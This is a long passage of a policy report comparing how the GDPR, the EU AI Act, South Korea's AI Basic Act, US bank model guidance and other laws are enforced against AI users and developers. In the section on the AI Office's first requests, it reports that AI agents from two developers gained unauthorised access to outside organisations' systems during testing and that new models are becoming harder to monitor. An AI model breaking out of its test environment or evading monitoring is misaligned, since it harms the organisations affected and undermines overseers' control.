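Announced fines overstate what companies pay. Courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, nearly 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in fines since 2018, according to an insurance broker's count in PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026). Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, had collected €20 million of the €4.04 billion it had imposed since 2020, according to Digital Watch's *Billions in data protection fines remain unpaid*. These totals cover every kind of data protection breach, so they don't show how cases on automated decisions tend to end.

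Organizations often correct violations before regulators collect any fine. Uber stopped the conduct and the Dutch tax administration deleted its data without waiting for a court. Orders and court rulings also changed what credit agencies must explain. Counting only collected fines would therefore understate the GDPR's effect, though nobody has published a count of corrections comparable to the ECB's.

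The record favours a general law in one important respect, because no authority for ride-hailing or food delivery had rules on algorithms that could have protected these workers. But the strength of the authority mattered too. The law firm AWO expected Britain's regulator to do little for workers managed by algorithms, even though Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Italy's authority, applying closely related law, inspected a delivery company without waiting for a complaint. The contrast is only suggestive, because AWO was assessing a hypothetical case.

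Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A company could then decide by software alone even where a person could have made the decision. PPC Land notes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text.

### The AI Act's bans and postponed duties

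European authorities can already enforce the AI Act's bans on the worst uses of AI, but they cannot yet enforce its duties on high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those bans; duties to disclose AI and label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
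| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The bans were binding for eighteen months before enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how three bodies share enforcement. The Commission's AI Office covers systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those of the EU's own institutions. The public can report suspected breaches to the AI Office through an online tool, and insiders can do so confidentially through a separate channel.

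The Commission acknowledged that effective enforcement depends on member states designating national authorities and giving them enough resources. In March 2026, many states had still not notified a contact point. In a country that has not designated its authority, a small company could illegally sell software that manipulates vulnerable customers. The AI Office would not be responsible for the software, and no national official would have clear power to stop it.

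By early December 2026, authorities had had only four months to act on the bans. The Uber case took about six years from complaint to fine, so the number of decisions in those four months is no guide to how strict the enforcers will be. In January 2026 the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to open an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The new ban on such systems came almost a year later.

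The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Commission justified moving the dates by saying that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards and that member states had been slow to designate authorities and the independent bodies that check products. These reasons are plausible, because without standards a provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and in many countries it would have had nobody to ask.

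The EU's delay also supports the objection that lawmakers who start with a general law write duties before anyone knows how to test compliance. Legislators set a deadline that depended on standards that did not yet exist, then had to postpone it. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant in the EU must rely on older laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR and discrimination law.

### South Korea's grace period

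South Korea postponed most enforcement of its AI Basic Act for at least a year after the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The exceptions to this delay for serious social harm cover deaths and human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration.

Enforcement will be mild even after the grace period. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that the law has no criminal penalties and that officials can fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. New York City's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day could exceed that in two weeks. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million.

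South Korea's duties on high-risk systems may not apply to anyone yet. The law calls these systems "high-impact AI", which Jie describes as fully automated systems in critical fields such as energy, transport and finance. The government said in January that no domestic service met the definition, though highly autonomous vehicles might in future. It also believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the threshold for the law's safety duties on very large models. If "fully automated" excludes any system in which a person makes the final decision, a Korean bank could avoid the duties by having an employee approve each loan. Korean courts have not yet had a case in which they could narrow that exemption, as European judges did with Article 22.

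*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a July review for the Stimson Center, a US think tank, found that the definition of high-risk systems was still unclear. The implementing decree leaves the ministry to decide which systems count, based on how widely people use them and how badly they could harm rights. Civil society groups object that companies have to produce documents while nobody checks whether the systems are safe.

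Lee again uses Grok as the example. Under the AI Basic Act, a company that let users turn ordinary photos into sexual ones would only have to label the results, with a fine of up to 30 million won for failing to do so. Under South Korea's law on sexual violence, someone who makes such an image to distribute it can face five years in prison. The narrower law is much stricter here, but it punishes the person who makes the image, not the company that supplies the tool.

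Officials have said they may extend the grace period beyond January 2027, depending on international standards and market conditions. One lawmaker had proposed delaying the whole law until January 2029. Lee reports that the EU's delays influenced the decision to have a grace period, and recommends enforcing the law in phases, with higher fines, instead of extending the period.

### Not yet enforced or not enforceable

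The four questions about controls give quite different answers for the three laws, and for different parts of the same law.

| Question | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, bans | AI Act, high-risk duties | South Korea's Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule state a test? | Partly: whether a person really decided | Partly: "harmful" manipulation needs judgement | For records and procedures, but seldom for performance | Yes for notices and labels; unclear for high-impact AI |
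| Can an authority obtain the evidence? | Yes, including trade secrets | Yes, where a country has designated an authority | Yes, once the duties apply | Yes, through investigations |
| Has it looked? | Yes, on complaint and on its own initiative | Enforcement began in August 2026 | Not yet; duties start in December 2027 | Generally deferred until at least January 2027 |
| Did anything follow? | Orders, corrections and fines, some under appeal | Too early to judge | Not yet | Fines generally deferred |

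Some duties have a test, an authority and a penalty, and are not yet enforced only because they have not taken effect. South Korea's requirement to tell users about AI is one of these, and an inspector could start checking services the day after the grace period ends. Waiting does not make a duty enforceable if it lacks a test or an authority, or if no system falls under it. The South Korean government says that no domestic service qualifies as high-impact AI, so the country's duties on such systems currently cannot be enforced.

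Some of the AI Act's high-risk duties will be easier to enforce than others. From December 2027 a supervisor will be able to penalise a bank that has no technical file for its scoring model. Even then, the duty to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy could remain very hard to enforce unless a standard or guideline sets a figure.

### Whether companies prepare early

Defenders of general laws reply that a distant deadline changes what companies do before it arrives. A bank that expects to hand over a technical file in 2027 has to start documenting its models well before then. On this view, a count of penalties leaves out most of a law's effect.

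Some evidence suggests that companies are paying attention to the EU's AI Act. More than 180 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by the time the labelling duties took effect. Most of the banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops had assessed their own AI systems against the Act, though seldom in depth. Neither signing the code nor completing a self-assessment shows that a company's systems have improved.

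The evidence from South Korea is less encouraging. In a Startup Alliance survey in December 2025, a month before the law took effect, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. Start-ups had an interest in saying so while the government was settling the terms of the grace period, and a company can feel unready while it is preparing. The government had also made preparation difficult by publishing a draft of the detailed rules in September 2025, after promising it by the end of June.

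Postponement weakens the defenders' reply in another way. If a company expected the EU's duties to start in August 2026 and paid for compliance work early, it gained little over a competitor that waited. If companies expect another delay, waiting becomes the cheaper choice.

The GDPR is the only test with several years of results. EU lawmakers adopted it in 2016, two years before it applied, so Uber and Foodinho both had notice. Authorities still found that both companies had automated decisions about workers without the required safeguards. Companies that prepared well don't appear in a list of fines, so we can't tell from these cases how many did. An authority could find out by inspecting a representative sample of companies soon after a duty takes effect, including those nobody has complained about.

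## Which order reaches general-purpose models

A sector supervisor oversees the firm that uses a model but usually has no power over the company that made it. This matters little when a bank builds its own credit-scoring program, because the bank has the training data and test results. It matters much more when the bank rents a general-purpose model, such as a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) that answers customers' questions. An examiner can ask the bank how often the chatbot gets things wrong and who can switch it off, but the bank usually can't say what data the developer used or what the developer found when it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

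The developer's choices also affect every other company that rents the model. If the model tends to leak confidential data, hospitals and law firms that use it have the same problem as the bank, and a bank examiner can't make the developer fix it for all of them.

### What American bank regulators left out

The US guidance of April 2026 does not even cover the bank's side of this arrangement. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, says it excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that the new guidance replaced, had no such exclusion. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says bankers now have to sort out many questions about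 AI agents for themselves.

The regulators promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" that would ask in particular about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December, more than seven months later.

Examiners were still raising AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). That month, state attorneys general warned Congress about the danger AI poses to the financial system, according to American Banker's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). In October, six people familiar with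 the matter said regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026).

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's new term for AI. Under the framework, risk depends on what could go wrong and how much a system can do without a person, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners can ask whether a person approves each action beforehand or only watches and steps in, and whether the bank has tested how it would stop a faulty agent.

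The OCC framework's wording is almost entirely permissive. For example, a bank "may" document what an agent is for and which data it can use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the OCC set no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. A bank can therefore give poor answers without violating a standard. A rule on supervisory findings that took effect two days earlier also limits when an examiner can demand a correction.

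US bank regulators had fifteen years of experience with model guidance when they decided that it should not cover the newest models. This is some evidence against the view that early sector rules prepare regulators for later ones. Some of what they learned did carry over, since the OCC suggests that examiners adapt the older principles on validation and monitoring. But even a binding version of the guidance would govern how a bank uses a model, not how the developer trains it.

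### Oversight of banks' suppliers

Supervisors can reach a developer through the banks that buy from it. American regulators expect a bank to assess its suppliers before signing a contract and to monitor them afterwards. The bank can ask the developer for test results and write audit rights into the contract, although a small bank has little bargaining power over a company with millions of customers.

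The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is more specific. Schwab and colleagues report that its guidance calls on licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. An examiner could check whether the review was done, but because it covers only security, it would not reveal a model that gives customers bad financial advice.

The EU supervises some suppliers directly. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate technology suppliers that are critical to finance. They consider how many important firms depend on a supplier, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. One of the three authorities oversees each designated supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises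 and recommend changes. If a supplier does not cooperate with an inspection or a request for information, the authority can charge it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. The supplier can reject the recommendations but has to explain why. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the service.

The three authorities published their first list in November 2025, with 19 companies on it. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The authorities have to update the list every year, so they could add a developer if enough banks came to depend on its models.

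Many banks rent AI models through the cloud companies, so oversight under DORA could cover the service that delivers the model. However, DORA is about whether technology keeps running and resists attack. An overseer could ask whether a cloud provider would keep running through a long power cut, but would have much less reason to ask whether a model it hosts can help someone build a weapon.

Britain has a similar system. In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate critical suppliers, and the regulators' rules for those suppliers took effect in January 2025. By January 2026 the Treasury had designated none, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked it to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of that year.

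### The AI Office's powers over developers

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on companies that make general-purpose models. Each must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm such as help with chemical weapons or loss of human control, its developer must also test it with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

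Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties in three steps, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can include source code.
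3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

At the second and third steps, the office can first discuss the problem with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. Because the Commission imposes these fines itself, developers do not face 27 national authorities of varying strength, as they do under data protection law.

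No bank supervisor has comparable powers over a developer. The European Commission has also opened a confidential channel through which a company that builds products on a general-purpose model can report the model's developer to the AI Office. For example, a software company that sells a lending tool to banks could report missing documentation, which the AI Office can demand from the developer.

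The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models come from a chapter that lawmakers added during the negotiations, partly in response to ChatGPT and similar systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal was also a general law, but it was organised around uses such as credit and recruitment and had no such chapter. A general law based only on a list of uses would leave general-purpose models nearly as unregulated as a banking rule does.

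The Act sets few minimum standards that models must meet. For example, it requires developers to publish a training summary, which a supervisor can easily check, but it does not specify how well a model must resist misuse. Developers largely test their own models, and they must report serious incidents "without undue delay" rather than within a fixed number of days. A voluntary code of practice, signed by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and others, provides more detail. Schwab and colleagues note that the code binds only its signatories, and that standards bodies have not yet produced a harmonised standard for these models.

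It is also unclear how far the EU's duties affect a model made abroad. A developer could sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to its European customers, complying cheaply without changing the model. Schwab and colleagues also set out the opposing argument, that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a signatory will find it easier to follow them worldwide. Much depends on whether the AI Office asks developers to change their models or only to describe them.

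The office's size may limit what it can ask. Before the powers took effect, Christoph wrote that the unit responsible for the riskiest models was small and that few independent experts could evaluate those models. The think tank Pour Demain had recommended having at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, has seen the requests from the recipients' side. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He now thinks the office expects developers to have worked out which rules apply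 to them, drafted their documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside organisations' systems without permission. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

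Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in October that the office had sent requests to developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name the developers. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

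Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. If that exemption applies, the EU's strongest rules for models would not cover the stage when these agents escaped.

There are two possible replies. The exemption protects only a model that is not yet on the market, so it would not help a company that was testing a model it already sold. It also excludes testing in "real world conditions", and an agent inside another organisation's network is in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape is not a planned trial. A court might find the first reply more convincing, but that reply depends on which models the companies were testing and whether customers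 in the EU could already use them.

The AI Office can ask questions despite the dispute. The dispute would matter more if the Commission tried to fine a developer for the incidents, because the developer could then challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarised the questions on 24 November, reported no fine or formal proceeding against either company. By then, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell had urged EU leaders to back every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. They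 also wanted the EU to check developers' claims for itself, such as those about test results and the amount of computing used.

The absence of a fine after four months is weak evidence that the AI Office is lenient. The Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, and none of those cases led to a fine in the first year. The answers the AI Office obtained about incidents in two American companies' testing are better evidence of its reach. A bank supervisor could have asked its banks only whether they used the models.

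### Privacy cases against chatbot makers

Data protection authorities had acted against developers more than three years earlier, using a general law with no rules specific to chatbots. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took the service offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

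The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis and for weak age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot, Grok, on European users' public posts. X suspended the practice, and the case closed without a judgment the following month, when X agreed to make the suspension permanent. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts.

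These authorities got their quickest results by interrupting a service or going to court before training had gone further, not by imposing fines. Their powers cover only personal data, so they can ask whether a developer had the right to use someone's posts, but not whether the finished model can break into a computer network.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues counted how often governments regulate general-purpose models through sector rules. Of the 101 documents they had collected by 30 July 2026, 25 applied to a single sector, and these held 97 of the 382 provisions, about a quarter in each case. Financial services had the most sector provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no sector documents.

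Sector provisions rarely concerned the model itself. Only 25 of the 97 applied to providers, and four of those were about evaluating the model. Three of the four came from health authorities in Singapore and one from Britain's competition regulator, and none was enforceable. Every enforceable sector provision applied to a system already running inside a supervised organisation. The finance documents held only about one in eighteen of the provisions in the collection but just over a quarter of all the enforceable guidance. Regulating by sector gives governments speed and enforceability but does not reach developers.

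General rules seldom bound developers either. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six were in binding law. Only two of those required a model's developer to evaluate it, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI Basic Act. Outside the EU, no provider had a binding duty to report serious incidents. South Korea's general law created no channel for such reports, so the only one in the study came from voluntary guidelines for financial firms. South Korean officials were consulting on a notice for the most powerful models that might fill part of this gap.

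These counts are a poor test of whether sector rules or general laws work better:

- The researchers recorded one provision for each section of a document, so a high count shows that a government wrote a lot, not that its rules are strict.
- They called a document horizontal if it dealt with AI across industries. The other 76 documents therefore include many strategies, guidelines and unpassed bills as well as general laws.
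- They included only documents that dealt with general-purpose models or the risks specific to them. Older banking rules that affect a bank's use of such a model without mentioning it do not appear.
- They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.
- They did not compare dates to see which kind of rule came first.

The study is more useful as evidence about who has duties. It shows that a government can have many documents on general-purpose AI, across several sectors, without having any binding rule for the company that makes the model.

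### Rules written for the technology

The two countries missing from that study have written rules specifically for the makers of powerful or public-facing models. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the CAC counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. The system is therefore in regular use, but the figures don't include how many applicants officials turned down or what changes they required from the others.

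The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In April 2025 it began one against the misuse of AI. Its targets included unfiled services, face- and voice-cloning tools, and unlabeled generated content. In the first phase, by the CAC's own count, officials acted against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and removed more than 960,000 pieces of content. Most of this work concerned apps and posts, so it shows that the CAC can remove a product quickly but is little evidence of how well the CAC controls what the underlying models can do.

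China's rules do not apply to companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank that uses a model only to help staff draft loan reports therefore has no filing duty under them, although its financial supervisor may still ask about the model. American bank supervision has the opposite gap, since examiners can review the bank's internal tool but not the developer.

California and New York have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not. As with bank models, the company sets its own limits, but the public can read them. New York's Responsible AI Safety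 and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, contains similar duties.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (arithmetic operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, with other criteria |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | None in the AI Basic Act |
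| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won (about $20,300) |
| Enforcement | Since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Generally deferred until at least January 2027 |

The state laws set clearer deadlines than the EU does, so officials can more easily tell whether a company reported an incident late. But the EU's AI Office can examine a model and order changes to it, whereas California officials mostly depend on what a developer publishes or reports. California also doesn't require companies to report near misses and has no method for combining related incidents that are each too small to count, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite.

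None of these measures depended on a general AI law or sector rules coming first. China and the United States have no general AI law, and California passed its developer law without one. South Korea wrote its threshold for large models into a general law, but its government thought that no existing model met it. Whether a law reaches developers depends mostly on whether it names them as the party with the duty.

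A sector supervisor can still end up enforcing such a law. New York placed its new office for overseeing frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which licenses and examines banks and insurers. From January 2027 the office will have the support of an established regulator, though most of the department's other staff will have experience with companies that use models rather than develop them.

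## Whether early sector rules last and lead to a general law

Supporters of sector rules expect early rules to stay in place, become stricter and eventually lead to a general law. Recent events only partly support this view. In 2026 American regulators replaced the oldest guidance on banks' models with looser guidance, while Canada's bank regulator has widened its own. The EU and Colorado have had to work out how their older sector rules fit with a later general law.

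### What replaced SR 11-7

SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, until the three main federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

| Question about the scoring program | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks is the text for? | No size limit, though the FDIC applied it mainly above $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
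| Does it belong in an inventory? | Yes | An inventory is "common industry practice" |
| How often should the bank review it? | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Who should validate it? | Generally people independent of its developers | People independent enough to be objective |
| What should the board do? | Approve the policy on models and review it every year | No specific task |

The new text leaves an examiner almost nothing to mark yes or no from the bank's files.

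The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also let a bank decide that a model is immaterial, based on its purpose and how much the bank relies on it. The bank may then need only to identify the model and watch for changes that would make it matter more. The OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks and found that some had already rated AI models as low risk, so this freedom could leave more AI models with little testing.

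The definition of a model is also narrower, covering only "complex" methods and excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without statistical theory. A program that learns from past loans still counts, but a checklist that rejects everyone below a certain income probably does not. JPMorgan's faulty value-at-risk model of 2012, which ran on spreadsheets, would probably still count because it applied statistical theory, but an examiner might first have to argue that it does.

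The regulators attributed the change to their supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. They wrote that a practice suited to one bank may not suit another with different risks. This is a reasonable point about small banks, which may gain little from reviewing every simple model each year. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation.

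The revised guidance says non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This changed little in law, because the agencies' 2021 rules already barred examiners from criticising a bank for departing from guidance, but it did remove an ambiguity. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the 2011 text tied many provisions to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored one. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the notice to FDIC-supervised banks, says instead that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism, which suggests that a departure could still count against a bank that has other problems.

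The loss of detail matters more than the promise. Some commenters on the regulators' August rule about supervisory findings argued that weak processes often come before losses, and the same objection applies here. A scoring model usually gets worse gradually as the applicants change, and a yearly review can catch this before defaults rise. Without a fixed interval, a bank can put off the review to cut costs, and an OCC or FDIC examiner must then show that material harm could reasonably be expected in order to demand one.

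Large banks may well keep their inventories and validation teams, which took years to build and help them avoid losses, but seven months is too short a time to tell. If banks do keep them, the practices that SR 11-7 encouraged will have outlasted the guidance, though examiners will find it harder to correct a bank that drops them.

### The withdrawn circulars on credit denials

Almost a year earlier, in May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had withdrawn 67 guidance documents, including two circulars on lenders' use of AI. In the first, from 2022, the bureau explained that federal law required lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithm was too complex to understand. In the second, from 2023, it added that a lender could not simply pick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, for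 instance, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation.

The duty to give reasons survived because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a regulation under it. A court could still reach the circulars' conclusions from the law itself. But lenders and examiners lost the official examples of how this old duty applies to a new kind of model, which had made the duty easier to test.

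### Withdrawing guidance and postponing a statute

Agencies can write and withdraw guidance quickly because it can skip notice and comment, the procedure in which an American agency publishes a draft and considers public comments before finishing it. Neither SR 11-7 nor its replacement went through that procedure. Changing a statute takes more people and more time.

| Rule | Legal form | What happened to it |
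|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 | Guidance | Three agencies replaced it after 15 years in use |
| Circulars on credit denials | Guidance | One agency withdrew them after about three years and 20 months |
| Colorado insurers' reports on testing | Part of a binding regulation | One agency suspended them through a bulletin |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Statute | The legislature postponed it, then replaced it before it started |
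| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Statute | Parliament and the Council postponed them by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products |

The European Commission proposed postponing it in November 2025, and lawmakers took until the following summer to agree on the delay and bring it into force. During those months, opponents could object in public and bargain over the text, whereas banks' customers had no such opportunity before the April guidance appeared.

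Even so, both statutes in the table changed before any company had to comply. Few people defend a duty that has not taken effect, because nobody has yet used the rights it creates and many companies have not yet paid to comply. Binding laws that have applied for years have held up better. The EU's rules on banks' internal models have applied since 2014 and the GDPR since 2018, although the Commission now wants to loosen the GDPR's article on automated decisions.

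The two kinds of change also affect people differently. When the bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, they removed expectations that examiners had been using for years. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties instead made job applicants and borrowers wait longer for protection that lawmakers had promised. Counting how often governments change each kind of rule would miss this difference.

### How the AI Act fits around banking law

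The AI Act is meant to keep banks from having to do the same work twice. A bank can meet most of the duty to have a quality management system by following its existing governance rules, and it can keep the technical file and automatic logs with the records that financial law already requires. A bank that buys its scoring program from someone else meets its duty to monitor the program by following those governance rules.

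The Act normally makes national financial supervisors responsible for enforcing it at the institutions they already oversee, though a member state may choose another authority if the state ensures co-ordination. Supervisors of euro-area banks must also tell the ECB anything they learn that could matter for its own supervision.

In November 2025 the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervisors, published a comparison of the Act's requirements for credit scoring with EU banking and payments law. The authority found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected that banks would need some effort to combine the two sets of rules. It planned to help the different supervisors work together during 2026 and 2027.

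The comparison is good evidence that a bank can obey both laws. It is weaker evidence of how much work complying with one law saves under the other, because the agency compared only the texts, and no supervisor had yet applied the Act to a scoring model. For example, a bank could reuse its independent validation report as evidence of the program's accuracy, but would also have to check the training data for bias against groups of applicants. A banking supervisor with long experience of default rates may have little experience of judging such bias checks.

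### Whether sector law should come first in the EU

Makers of regulated products such as medical devices have a harder problem than banks, because their products already need a safety assessment under sector law and the AI Act adds requirements that may overlap with it. This possible overlap became the main dispute when lawmakers negotiated amendments to the Act in 2026.

Germany wanted sector rules to take precedence over the AI Act, according to *Sectoral interplay set to be key sticking point* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The European Parliament wanted to build the AI duties into existing product laws. In April, Parliament's negotiators rejected a compromise. Centre-right members were behind the push for integration, according to *EU lawmakers, countries butt heads on AI Act's sectoral interplay* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Some member states replied that integration could weaken protection and fragment compliance,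 and asked for targeted fixes and clearer guidance instead.

Integration could simplify compliance for manufacturers. A company that makes a program for reading X-rays could prepare one file for one assessor, under a law its staff already know. The Act already treats cars and aircraft in roughly this way, since its requirements apply to them only when lawmakers amend the rules for those sectors.

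Opponents of integration had the stronger argument about consistency. If each product law contained its own AI duties, lawmakers would have to update them one at a time, and a data quality requirement could come to mean different things for a toy and a medical device. The Commission had proposed a general law partly to avoid this. Giving sector law precedence would be a larger change, because a weak or silent sector rule could displace a stricter general one.

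The amendment did not give sector law general precedence over the Act. Medical devices and other regulated products with high-risk AI are still subject to the Act's duties, but these now start on 2 August 2028, eight months after those for lenders and employers. Manufacturers therefore got more time, and the supervisors of their products will have to apply both sets of rules.

### Insurers' filings in Colorado

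Colorado offers the closest comparison because the same legislature wrote both a sector law and a general one. Its 2021 statute on insurers' use of outside data led to a binding regulation in 2023, and the Division of Insurance has since collected several rounds of reports. Life insurers had to describe their progress by 1 June 2024, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Insurance Division Adopts Proposed Algorithm and Predictive Model Governance Regulation* (2023). By that December they had to show that they complied or submit a plan to correct their faults, according to slides the Colorado Division of Insurance (2023) presented to other states' regulators. Insurers also remain responsible for models they buy from other companies.

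Car and health insurers followed the same steps about a year and a half later. Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) gives 1 December 2025 as the date for their progress reports and 1 July 2026 for their first yearly compliance reports.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin B-10.001 Concerning Attestations for Insurers that Do Not Use ECDIS* also requires a statement from insurers that use neither outside consumer data nor models that rely on it. The statement must say so unambiguously, and an officer must sign it. An insurer that files nothing is therefore in breach. New York City's hiring law has no equivalent requirement, so a missing audit there does not prove a violation.

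The Division has made much less progress on testing models for discrimination. Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) describes a draft rule that the Division published on 27 September 2023, six days after it adopted the governance regulation. Under the draft, a life insurer would have estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses and compared approval rates, a test that an examiner could have checked with arithmetic. If one group's rate differed from that of white applicants by a statistically significant five percentage points or more, the insurer would have had to investigate which data caused the difference.

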